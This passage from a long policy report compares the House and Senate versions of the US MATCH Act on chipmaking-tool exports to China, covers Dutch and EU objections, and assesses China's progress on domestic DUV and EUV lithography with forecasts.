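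Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt from the ban on equipment sales, so TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix could keep importing machines under today's rules. A fab would lose the exemption if a Chinese company bought it, and new foreign-owned fabs would not qualify.

### Licences, servicing and parts

Under the House version, officials would apply a presumption of denial to applications to export key chokepoint equipment to China. The Senate version has a "policy of denying" those applications, which leaves less room for exceptions.

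Both versions give servicing the same very broad definition. Servicing includes installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether an engineer does the work in the fab or remotely, so a video call to help a customer find a fault would count.

The Senate version would also apply its policy of denial to servicing. The House version would require a licence for servicing but does not clearly state how officials should judge applications. One clause asks them to certify each year that they review servicing licences "under the same standard", directly after a clause about the presumption of denial. This could mean they should normally refuse, or only that the United States and its allies should apply the same test. In May, Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the presumption of denial would apply to servicing, according to Hoogeveen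 and Sjoerdsma's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), the official record of the exchange.

The final text seems closer to the House version on this point. People familiar with it told Eastland that toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban. The Commerce Department would decide how much servicing continued.

Permission to service a machine might still be of limited use at a designated fab, because the House version separately requires the United States to prohibit exports of all "applicable items" to these fabs from allies that have not matched its controls. These items would normally include spare parts, so ASML might be allowed to send an engineer to SMIC but not the parts needed for the repair.

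### How the bill reaches foreign goods

An "applicable item" is anything that US export rules cover or could cover. The House version includes foreign goods with any controlled American content, goods made with American technology, and goods containing chips presumed to come from American tools or designs. Every modern scanner contains such chips. The Senate version is slightly wider because it counts American content even if it is not controlled.

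The Bureau of Industry and Security already uses similar tests under the foreign direct product rule but exempts exports from the Netherlands and Japan. The House version suggests removing that exemption as one way to extend US control. Omroep Brabant's *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen* explains that this would not overrule Dutch law. ASML would need American approval in addition to its Dutch licence.

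The bill also allows the United States to restrict scanners indirectly, by forbidding the use of American components in those bound for China. This could have the same effect on ASML's sales as controlling the finished scanners. ASML makes light sources in San Diego, and the House version lists deep ultraviolet light sources among the components that officials should assess. The Netherlands disputes US authority over machines shipped from Veldhoven, but it has little basis for disputing US control of goods leaving California.

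### The House and Senate versions compared

The original House bill, which was stricter than its replacement, gave allies 150 days, named five Chinese companies and banned sales of cryogenic etching tools throughout China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Review of equipment and fabs | Within 90 days | Within 60 days |
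| Progress report on diplomacy | Within 120 days | Within 90 days (a briefing) |
| Deadline for allies | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 60 days | 90 days |
| Chinese chip companies designated | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC | The same three, Huawei, Hua Hong |
| Immersion machines for Chinese-owned fabs | Presumption of denial | Policy of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required | Licence required, policy of denial |
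| Expiry | After five years | None |

Reports differ on which deadline is in the final bill. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* puts the deadline for allies at eight months, which matches the House version. A Politico report relayed by the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos on 4 December puts it at 150 days. Bloomberg's account of the softer servicing rule also suggests the House version, but negotiators could have combined the House's approach to servicing with the Senate's deadline.

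### What would happen after the bill became law

Suppose President Trump signed the House version on 31 December 2026. The process would then run as follows:

1. **Review.** By 31 March 2027, the Commerce and State departments would list the key equipment and fabs, and identify controls that allies had not matched.
2. **Diplomacy.** American diplomats would start asking allies for matching controls immediately. By 30 April they would report to Congress on their progress and on any incentives that allies might need.
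3. **Certification.** By 28 August, officials would have to certify that all allied suppliers had matched the controls, or list the countries that had not. The Commerce Department would also have to tighten its controls on American equipment by then.
4. **Extension.** The Commerce Department could postpone the certification to 27 October if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. It would have to show what it had done to prevent China from stockpiling machines in the meantime.
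5. **US controls.** The department would apply American rules to exports from each country on the list, and write to the heads of the affected companies about the penalties for breaking them.

If an ally complied later, the United States could lift its controls on that country's exports. It would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own controls. The law would expire at the end of 2031.

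The Senate version would set a deadline of 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the longest extension, but would make the US controls less automatic. The House version requires them unless officials certify that allies have adopted matching controls, while the Senate version requires them only after officials certify that an ally has failed to do so, that diplomacy has been exhausted and that further delay would materially undermine US security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands could therefore delay the controls more easily under the Senate version, despite its shorter deadline.

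Either deadline would be tight by past standards. The House version allows at most about 10 months and the Senate version eight. The Netherlands brought in its first DUV licence requirement about 11 months after the US controls of October 2022. It took another 11 months to follow the American restrictions on the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

EU law adds another difficulty. Sjoerdsma told parliament that Dutch export policy does not single out countries, that officials judge each application on its merits, and that export controls are not export bans. A formal presumption against China would be hard to reconcile with that policy. Both versions of the bill would accept other policies with "the same practical effect", so the Netherlands could in principle comply by refusing applications to export to China one by one, though American officials would decide whether that was enough.

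The MATCH Act would affect the three buyers of an NXT:1980i from the earlier example very differently. The table assumes that the House version is in force and that the Netherlands has not matched the US controls.

| | Advanced SMIC fab | Chinese-owned mature fab | Existing foreign-owned fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | Prohibited | US licence, normally refused | Dutch licence, as now |
| Spare parts from the Netherlands | Prohibited if they are "applicable items" | US licence if the review lists the part | As now |
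| Servicing by ASML | US licence | US licence | Probably as now |

The biggest change would be for mature-node fabs, which can often buy this scanner today. The bill would treat nearly every Chinese-owned fab as a risk, whatever chips it makes.

### The bill's passage through Congress

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the House bill in early April 2026. Republican senators Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch introduced the Senate version on 13 April with Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the amended House bill 36 to 8 later that month.

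On November 12th, the Republican chairs of the House committees on foreign affairs, intelligence and the Chinese Communist Party jointly called for the MATCH Act to be included in the defence bill. By the 25th, Ricketts's office expected it to be included, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

The Senate Banking Committee is responsible for the Senate version, so its Republican chair, Tim Scott, had to agree. He first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Eastland's sources expected negotiators to release the full package within days.

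Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and Trump has to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, but this year's faces other disputes. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reports that twelve senators want to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel. They include Elizabeth Warren, who supports the MATCH Act. Trump could veto the whole bill, as he did with the defence bill in 2020, but Congress overrode that veto.

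### The sponsors' case

The sponsors mainly argue that Chinese chipmakers can get from allied companies what American companies cannot legally supply. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes servicing as the most important example. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the Netherlands and Japan have reportedly limited this work on terms that are not public.

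Baumgartner also wants to stop Chinese companies from using front companies and shipments through third countries. The Senate version would automatically cover a designated company's subsidiaries, including any it created later.

Equal treatment matters to American toolmakers, which lose business when foreign competitors can serve customers they cannot. The House version forbids officials from using the extension in ways that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied competitors. But the bill would equalise the rules mainly by tightening them for everyone. Applied Materials earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, so it could lose sales too.

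The security argument for the bill concerns AI. Both versions state that AI is transforming military affairs and the balance of power, and they link China's leading chipmakers to "Military-Civil Fusion", the Chinese policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. According to IO+, FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, considers DUV machines the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control. SMIC makes AI chips with immersion machines, but tracing a particular machine to a military use is hard, and many of the machines the bill would block would make chips for cars and appliances.

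John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has also appealed to Dutch commercial interests. He told the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, predicts instead that a ban would speed up China's development of rival machines.

### Does the president need a new law?

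Trump could already do much of what the MATCH Act requires. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion article by amuse on X that is sympathetic to Trump, points out that the president already controls exports of anything under US jurisdiction. Existing law tells him to seek allied cooperation "to the extent possible". The MATCH Act would set a deadline and a required result, so he could not accept a weaker Dutch offer in return for something else.

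The article cites two cases in which diplomacy worked. In Trump's first term, an EUV machine bound for China had too little American content for Washington to block it. Secretary of state Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, American officials shared an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch licence lapsed. Later, the United States restricted the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and the Netherlands adopted its own controls.

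The sponsors doubt that this administration will use its powers. ChinaTalk notes that the United States has not substantially updated its controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024 and has considered relaxing some of them. In 2025 the administration also suspended the Affiliates Rule in a trade deal. A law would make it harder for a president to trade away these controls. The House version expires after five years, however, so ChinaTalk overstates its effect by calling the resulting controls "almost immutable".

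Trump already has most of the necessary powers, as the critics say, but the sponsors complain that he hasn't used them. A fixed deadline could also help American negotiators by letting them tell the Dutch that Congress had left them no choice. The White House has already given European officials a similar answer, responding to their complaints about the bill by saying that the idea came from Congress and that the administration had not wanted it, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, a Romanian summary of the Politico report.

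### Why the Netherlands and the EU object

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond US borders. Sjoerdsma told parliament in May that each country is responsible for its own export law. A Dutch minister could therefore support a ban on immersion machines and still oppose Washington's power to impose one. Sjoerdsma also said that the Netherlands shares its partners' general concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but prefers a "surgical" approach based on specific security risks.

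Prime minister Rob Jetten also argues that existing rules and agreements make the bill unnecessary, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. This argument is harder to defend, because ASML probably sold China at least 70 immersion machines in 2025 under those rules, and a machine sold for mature chips can later help make AI chips. The Dutch government may accept that risk, but the bill's sponsors do not.

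Dutch opposition became much more public as the defence bill advanced. In June, Sjoerdsma raised concerns with commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). In mid-November, the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Foreign minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands aimed to prevent the bill from passing. The next day, the cabinet said that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its laws (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Kabinet over Match Act*).

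The Dutch parliament then took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress. In the letter, it argues that the bill replaces partnership with coercion, according to Omroep Brabant's *Kamer schrijft opvallende brief aan collega's in Washington over ASML*. On 4 December Jetten announced that his cabinet had sent a letter too. He plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but Congress may already have voted by then.

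The European Commission first voiced its concerns publicly on 30 November. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that allies should discuss and agree export controls, not impose them on one another. Oikonomikos Tachydromos reports that he privately urged EU trade ministers to keep a low profile to avoid a backlash in Washington. The Commission is also in a weak position to negotiate because, although it runs EU trade policy, national governments control export licences.

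Other European countries have a direct interest because the bill covers components as well as finished machines. Digi24 says it could affect the German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf. Germany could therefore count as an allied supplier that has to match the US controls. Jetten says several European countries support the Dutch position.

European governments may have acted too late to change the bill. For months they assumed that Trump's willingness to bargain over chip controls would stop it, and an industry representative told Politico that governments had only just realised what was happening. When Politico asked Ricketts whether he would soften the bill to protect European industry, he said no.

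### Japan's quieter approach

The bill would also restrict sales by Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron. Japan's government and the companies are worried, but they have mainly tried to change the bill through private contacts in Congress. According to Oikonomikos Tachydromos, they got the impression that the sponsors might drop some of the broader provisions. One person familiar with the talks said lawmakers understood the Japanese concerns.

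The softer rule on servicing suggests that lawmakers were open to some changes, whoever persuaded them. But Eastland's sources describe the changes as minimal overall, and Japanese toolmakers would still lose access to many Chinese customers. Nikon's position also matters to the Netherlands, because if only the Dutch matched the US controls, Chinese fabs could buy immersion machines from Nikon until the United States restricted those too.

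### What Europe could do in response

Sjoerdsma (2026) told the Dutch parliament in June that EU law offers several ways to limit the effect of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but would not speculate about which the government might use. Two EU laws are the most obvious candidates.

The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws and lets them sue for losses that those laws cause. It currently applies to some US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and would cover the MATCH Act only if the Commission added it to the list. ASML would then be unable to obey the American rules without breaking EU law. Defying them would break US law, and would be very hard for a company with factories, suppliers and major customers in the United States.

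The anti-coercion instrument, in force since 2023, would put the burden on the United States instead. It allows the EU to respond with tariffs or limits on services, investment and public contracts when a foreign country uses trade measures to force a policy change on a member. The MATCH Act seems to fit that description, because it threatens Dutch exports in order to change Dutch licensing policy. But a qualified majority of EU governments would have to agree that coercion had taken place, and many of them want to avoid another trade dispute with Trump.

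The Netherlands could also use ASML as leverage, because Intel and Micron need its machines as much as Chinese chipmakers do. The Dutch government could delay export licences or threaten to. Jetten would not say whether he would do this, only that the Netherlands had to be prepared for everything. The threat would be very risky, because ASML cannot build its most advanced machines without parts from California and Connecticut, which the United States could withhold in return.

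## China's effort to build its own lithography machines

Chinese companies have built immersion DUV scanners and a prototype that produces EUV light, but there is no public evidence that either makes chips in volume. The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna planned to build about five immersion machines in 2026, while ASML expected to ship about 130. ASML says a total ban on its sales would speed up this work. That is probably true, although Aishengna currently has enough customers and too few parts.

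### The projects and their status

A prototype shows that the main parts of a scanner work together. To print working chips, the machine must also align dozens of layers accurately enough for the circuits to connect. A chipmaker will rely on it for volume production only if it can do this on thousands of wafers a day with few breakdowns. These steps can be many years apart. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but commercial chips made with EUV did not appear until 2019, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

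Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has worked on scanners since 2002. It has had some success with dry machines that use 365 nm (i-line) light, mostly in packaging, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. In November 2026 SMEE showed a model of its newest dry platform, which can use i-line or 248 nm light. According to Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, the company said that its machines at leading Chinese logic and memory makers had processed more than 10 million wafers and were running over 92 per cent of the time. If so, some of its machines are in volume production, but not many. At 100 wafers an hour, one machine would process about 800,000 wafers a year, so five machines could process 10 million in two and a half years.

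SMEE has done much worse with 193 nm light. In 2011 it built a prototype of the SSA600, a dry machine for 90 nm chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that the SSA600 was in mass production by May 2025, but the AI Futures Project found no commercial sales. In 2023 SMEE announced the SSA800, an immersion machine for 28 nm chips, but it has never installed one in a fab. An anonymous industry expert quoted in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* said that SMEE had been promising for about a decade that a 28 nm machine would arrive within six months.

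Shanghai Yuliangsheng, a subsidiary of the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier, has built an immersion scanner. SMIC has been testing it since September 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by TrendForce. The Financial Times compared the machine with ASML's NXT:1950i, which dates from 2008. Yuliangsheng may have delivered three machines for testing by the end of 2025, but nobody has confirmed this or published test results.

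Engineers from both companies now work for Aishengna, which two state-owned shareholders set up in August 2023. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* revealed the production effort in July 2026 without naming the company. Reuters then named Aishengna in a report that The Standard published as *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). Reuters's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

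Aishengna had delivered its first five immersion systems by the end of July, and fabs had begun validating them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). The planned customers were SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Validation could take many months, according to Slashdot's summary of the original report (2026). The term "mass production" therefore overstates Aishengna's progress, since it has delivered only five machines and chipmakers are still validating them.

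Like other process names, "28 nm" does not give the width of the lines. The Chinese scanner could in principle make 7 nm chips through multi-patterning, but only if it aligns the repeated exposures accurately enough.

The EUV project is at an earlier stage. In early 2025 a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype that almost fills a factory floor. By December it was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip, Reuters reported. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, helped reverse-engineer ASML's design. The team used parts from older ASML machines, sometimes bought through intermediaries, and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Such purchases could explain some of the American suspicions about EUV parts reaching China, even if ASML shipped none.

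Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to the Russian report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

| Machine | Prototype | Working chips | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE i-line and 248 nm | Yes | Yes, by SMEE's account | Yes, by SMEE's account |
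| SMEE SSA600, dry 193 nm | 2011 | Accounts conflict | Accounts conflict |
| SMEE SSA800, immersion | Announced in 2023 | No evidence | No |
| Yuliangsheng immersion | At SMIC since 2025 | Not confirmed | No, was aiming for 2027 |
| Aishengna immersion | First five delivered | Not confirmed | No, fabs are validating it |
| Shenzhen EUV | Produces light | No, official goal is 2028 | No |

### What the machines are made of

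Most components in Aishengna's scanner are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan. The reports do not identify the Japanese components, so outsiders cannot tell which parts of the machine China can make. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the investment bank UBS sees the most progress in light sources and laser subsystems, where Chinese patents have surged. Patents are only indirect evidence that a laser can run continuously in a fab.

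ASML's production EUV light sources deliver roughly 600 watts, according to Tom's Hardware. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a method that combines a laser with an electrical discharge. At a sixth of the power, each exposure would take up to six times as long.

Another group, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, fires a solid-state laser at its target and converts 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into EUV light. A commercial source needs to convert about 5.5 per cent. At 3.42 per cent, Lin's group would need a laser 1.6 times as powerful to produce the same amount of light.

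In autumn 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source with more than 15 watts of output at a fair, but did not switch it on. The company says 90 per cent of the components are domestic. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that Langdao measured the power at the plasma, before some of it is lost at the collecting mirror. ASML's demonstration machines had about 10 watts in 2007, measured after the mirror. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator instead, but this would need a ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference and remains an academic project.

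The EUV prototype's builders have struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's, and two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that this is largely why the machine lags behind ASML's. A state institute in Changchun got the prototype working by feeding EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. SMEE says it has full domestic control of the lenses in its dry machines. An immersion lens is harder to make because it must gather a much wider cone of light, and Aishengna has not disclosed who makes its immersion lens.

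The wafer stage and alignment sensors determine how accurately one layer lands on another. SMEE says that it makes its own twin stages and sensors, but that its accuracy and speed are still catching up with those of foreign machines. A Chinese government contract from December 2025 specified a 248 nm SMEE scanner with an overlay error of 15 nm, compared with 2.5 nm for ASML's best immersion machines. An error of 15 nm may be acceptable for coarse layers but would ruin SMIC's finest wiring, where the lines repeat every 32.5 nm. Aishengna has not published an overlay figure for its machine.

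Control software is the hardest part to assess. EUV scanners rely on millions of lines of code, and SMEE's list of the core systems it has mastered does not mention software. An engineer who takes a scanner apart can measure its lenses and motors but will not find readable source code. The AI Futures Project thinks AI coding agents could already help Chinese companies write their own control software.

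A scanner cannot print without photoresist, which is made separately. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the resist used with immersion machines. They have barely begun research on EUV resist. Fabs buy much of their resist from Japan, so a Japanese embargo could halt production on Chinese-made scanners as easily as on ASML's.

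### Chinese output compared with ASML's

Aishengna's five machines equal about 4 per cent of ASML's immersion shipments in 2026. If Aishengna builds 20 in 2027 and ASML builds 170 as planned, the share will be 12 per cent. These percentages overstate the Chinese contribution, because a slower or less reliable machine exposes fewer wafers. ASML's best immersion model can expose 330 wafers an hour.

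Chinese fabs also need far more machines than Aishengna can supply. By the estimate given earlier, they bought at least 70 immersion scanners from ASML in 2025, so 20 domestic ones would cover less than 30 per cent of a year's purchases. China has imported 343 DUV machines from ASML, according to VietTimes, and replacing them at 20 a year would take about 17 years.

Chinese scanners could help China make AI chips even before they are good enough to print those chips themselves. A chipmaker could use them to make 28 nm chips and move the ASML machines they replace to its advanced production lines. Twenty Chinese scanners used this way would matter, because printing the logic dies for all of Huawei's 2026 Ascend chips takes only about nine immersion machines.

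### How much of China's tool market is local

Chinese suppliers have gained market share much faster in other chipmaking equipment than in lithography. The broker Bernstein estimates that their share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. China's semiconductor industry association gives a higher figure, 35 per cent of fab purchases in 2025, and may be counting different equipment.

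The association puts the domestic share above 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition, 25 per cent in measurement and 18 per cent in lithography. Most of the domestic lithography tools are for older chips and packaging. The lithography figure looks too high if it measures spending. China paid ASML at least €5.5 billion for immersion machines in 2025, so Chinese scanner makers would have needed sales of at least €1.2 billion to reach 18 per cent. That is more than 80 machines at the roughly 110 million yuan (€14 million) price in SMEE's government contract. The association may have counted machines instead of their value, which would give cheap packaging tools as much weight as immersion scanners.

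Lithography makes up only a small part of Chinese suppliers' equipment sales, judging by Aishengna's output. Goldman Sachs forecasts that China will spend $44.3 billion on wafer-fab equipment in 2026, and Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers would get at least $11 billion of it. If Aishengna's five immersion scanners sold at ASML's price of nearly $90 million each, they would bring in about $450 million, or about 4 per cent of the domestic suppliers' sales and 1 per cent of the whole market.

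Naura, a Chinese company that makes etching and deposition tools, was the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker by sales in 2025 and has started to develop lithography tools. But its success with other tools does not show that China is close to building an immersion scanner, because chipmakers could adopt Chinese etching tools while still buying lithography machines from ASML.

### State money and buying rules

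The Chinese government supports lithography with investment, research grants and orders. The third phase of its main chip investment fund, the Big Fund, has about $47.5 billion and is redirecting some of it to lithography and chip-design software. Aishengna has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). Recruiters for a national drive to attract chip experts from abroad have offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan and help buying a home.

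CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* reports that some of the money has gone to duplicated projects and to politically protected ventures that have not become technically viable. In March 2026, senior Chinese industry figures, including a co-founder of SMIC, similarly called the country's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak". Aishengna reduces the duplication by combining the SMEE and Yuliangsheng teams.

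Publicity can also help a project raise money. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, says that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that prototypes attract funding (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects the publicity is also meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are futile.

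Since the end of 2025, chipmakers adding capacity in China have had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. A fab can comply without buying any of the new Chinese scanners, although Tom's Hardware argues that the rule guarantees them a customer base. ASML's total sales to China in 2024 equalled less than a quarter of the $49.5 billion the country spent on wafer-fab equipment that year, so a fab could buy all its scanners from ASML and still reach 50 per cent with Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools.

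### Would a total ban speed up Chinese development?

ASML has an obvious interest in arguing that a ban on sales to China would speed up Chinese work on rival machines, but the argument is plausible. A fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its wafers on a Chinese scanner, and a ban would remove that safer choice. Without real wafers, the Chinese company cannot find and fix its machine's faults. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic scanner in its fab.

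The journal American Affairs argues that the US controls of October 2022 also helped Chinese makers of other chipmaking tools break into leading fabs that had been reluctant to use their equipment. It expects that by 2028 new Chinese fabs will be able to run with half their tools made in China, even without government support. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* says that lost sales leave American toolmakers with less to spend on research.

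A ban on servicing would also free ASML's local engineers for other work. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, expects that Aishengna would probably take over ASML's machines in China. It could then hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and study their data. The staff would probably be the most valuable gain. People close to the EUV project told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. The ban would do less to increase access to hardware, because Chinese engineers already buy old ASML equipment at auction, and about 100 recent graduates work on taking parts apart and rebuilding them.

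Supporters of export controls reply that Beijing was already trying as hard as it could. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that reducing dependence on foreign chip tools was official Chinese policy before the United States began its recent controls in 2018. China had given SMEE the job of building a DUV scanner as early as 2002.

That reply is convincing about the government but less so about companies. SMEE had state support for two decades and still sold few advanced machines. Huawei became heavily involved only after it lost access to TSMC in 2020. SiCarrier followed in 2021, Yuliangsheng in 2022 and Aishengna in 2023, a month before the Dutch licence requirement for immersion machines took effect. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* also attributes Chinese buyers' move towards domestic chips to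 the controls. The restrictions seem to have given powerful companies a commercial reason to join what had been a state project.

China has had no legal access to EUV machines since 2019. That is as strong an incentive to build its own as any ban could provide, but China still has no EUV machine that makes chips. Delays at component suppliers limited Aishengna's output in 2026, so more orders would not have increased it. The MATCH Act would restrict foreign supplies to Chinese toolmakers, which could cut off Aishengna's Japanese parts.

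### What earlier controls did to Chinese innovation

Economists have reached conflicting conclusions about the effects of earlier US controls. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 rule on goods with possible military uses. US officials had planned to restrict 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review, which allowed the study to compare Chinese companies that imported the restricted products with companies that imported only products from the dropped categories.

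Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell 89.5 per cent below their earlier average. The affected importers raised their research spending by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies. The increases among importers came mainly from companies not owned by the state, so the finding may apply more to Huawei than to Aishengna.

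In *Technological Decoupling?* (2024), Cao, de Nicola and colleagues compared 182 Chinese companies on the US Entity List with similar unlisted ones and found that listing reduced both the number and the quality of their patents. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. However, patenting rose modestly in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned fields.

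Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no significant change in listed companies' research spending between 2015 and 2022. Research intensity, or spending relative to company size, did not rise either. The companies' total assets shrank, and Hayakawa and Yang suggest that this, rather than more research, may explain the higher research intensity reported in earlier studies. The companies under the strictest licensing policy also received more government subsidies. According to Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, listing cut revenue by 58 per cent and employment by 33 per cent but did not, on average, put companies out of business.

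These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of control. The 2007 rule restricted products, which gave an opportunity to Chinese companies that could make substitutes. The Entity List restricts particular companies, which lose suppliers and foreign partners. A ban on ASML's sales would affect Aishengna much as the 2007 rule affected makers of substitutes, while a ban on parts for Aishengna would work more like a listing. The MATCH Act combines both kinds of control.

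Patents and research spending also don't show that a company can build a working scanner, and none of the studies covers a product this difficult to make. ASML is probably right that a ban would speed up Chinese development over several years, mainly by giving domestic machines more time on real production lines. The studies cannot show whether a ban would save China one year or five.

### When Chinese machines might be ready

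The AI Futures Project forecasts when Chinese lithography machines will be in large-scale commercial use, with immersion machines for 7 nm chips and EUV machines for 5 nm chips. It bases the forecast on how long ASML and the wider industry took. One method counts from when each industry began work on the technology. The other matches China's latest prototype with an old ASML machine and adds the years ASML needed to get from that machine to large-scale commercial use.

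| Machine and method | Time taken outside China | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, by industry | 1988–2018, 30 years | 2002, SMEE begins | 2032 |
| Immersion, by industry | 1991–2018, 27 years | 2011, SMEE's first 248 nm machine | 2038 |
| Immersion, by product | 2007–2015, 8 years | 2025 prototype | 2033 |
| Immersion, by product | 2007–2018, 11 years | 2025 prototype | 2036 |
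| EUV, by industry | 1997–2020, 23 years | 2015, national plan | 2038 |
| EUV, by industry | 1997–2020, 23 years | 2021, larger effort | 2044 |
| EUV, by product | 2008–2020, 12 years | 2025 prototype | 2037 |
| EUV, by product | 2006–2020, 14 years | 2025 prototype | 2039 |

This method is limited because it relies almost entirely on one company, ASML. ASML had no reason to build a scanner for 7 nm chips before its customers wanted one, so a determined follower may need less time than ASML took. Chinese engineers also know which designs worked. ASML tried xenon in its EUV source before it settled on tin, and they can skip that step. Better AI could also speed up work on software, simulation and experiments. But China's component suppliers have less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf had when EUV development began, and one weak part can delay the whole machine.

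Other forecasts often sound much earlier or later because they refer to different events:

| Source | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Yuliangsheng's reported target | Mass production from 2027 | None given |
| Xiang Ligang, Chinese industry analyst | Domestic scanners more competitive in 2028–2030 | Not specified |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
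| UBS | High-volume production in 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Commercial 7 nm production around 2035 | Commercial 5 nm production in the late 2030s |
| Chinese government's reported goal | None given | First working chips in 2028 |
| People close to the EUV project | None given | First working chips in 2030 |
| Korean academics | None given | No viable machine within a decade |

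Xiang did not distinguish between types of scanner in his prediction to Zhang, reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026).

Several of these forecasts could be right at once. Aishengna could be producing immersion machines in volume by 2030, as UBS expects, and SMIC could still prefer ASML's for 7 nm chips. The EUV prototype could print a working chip in 2030 and still be a decade from commercial use. UBS places China roughly where ASML was in 2004, about 15 years before ASML's EUV machines went into mass production.

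China will most likely have domestic immersion machines for mature chips around 2030, immersion machines for 7 nm chips in the early or middle 2030s, and commercial EUV machines in the late 2030s. If Aishengna delivers close to 20 machines in 2027 and chipmakers use them to process wafers for paying customers, the earlier forecasts for immersion will look more credible. If 2027 is instead another year with five machines under test, the later forecasts will look more credible.

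## What a cut-off of sales and servicing would do

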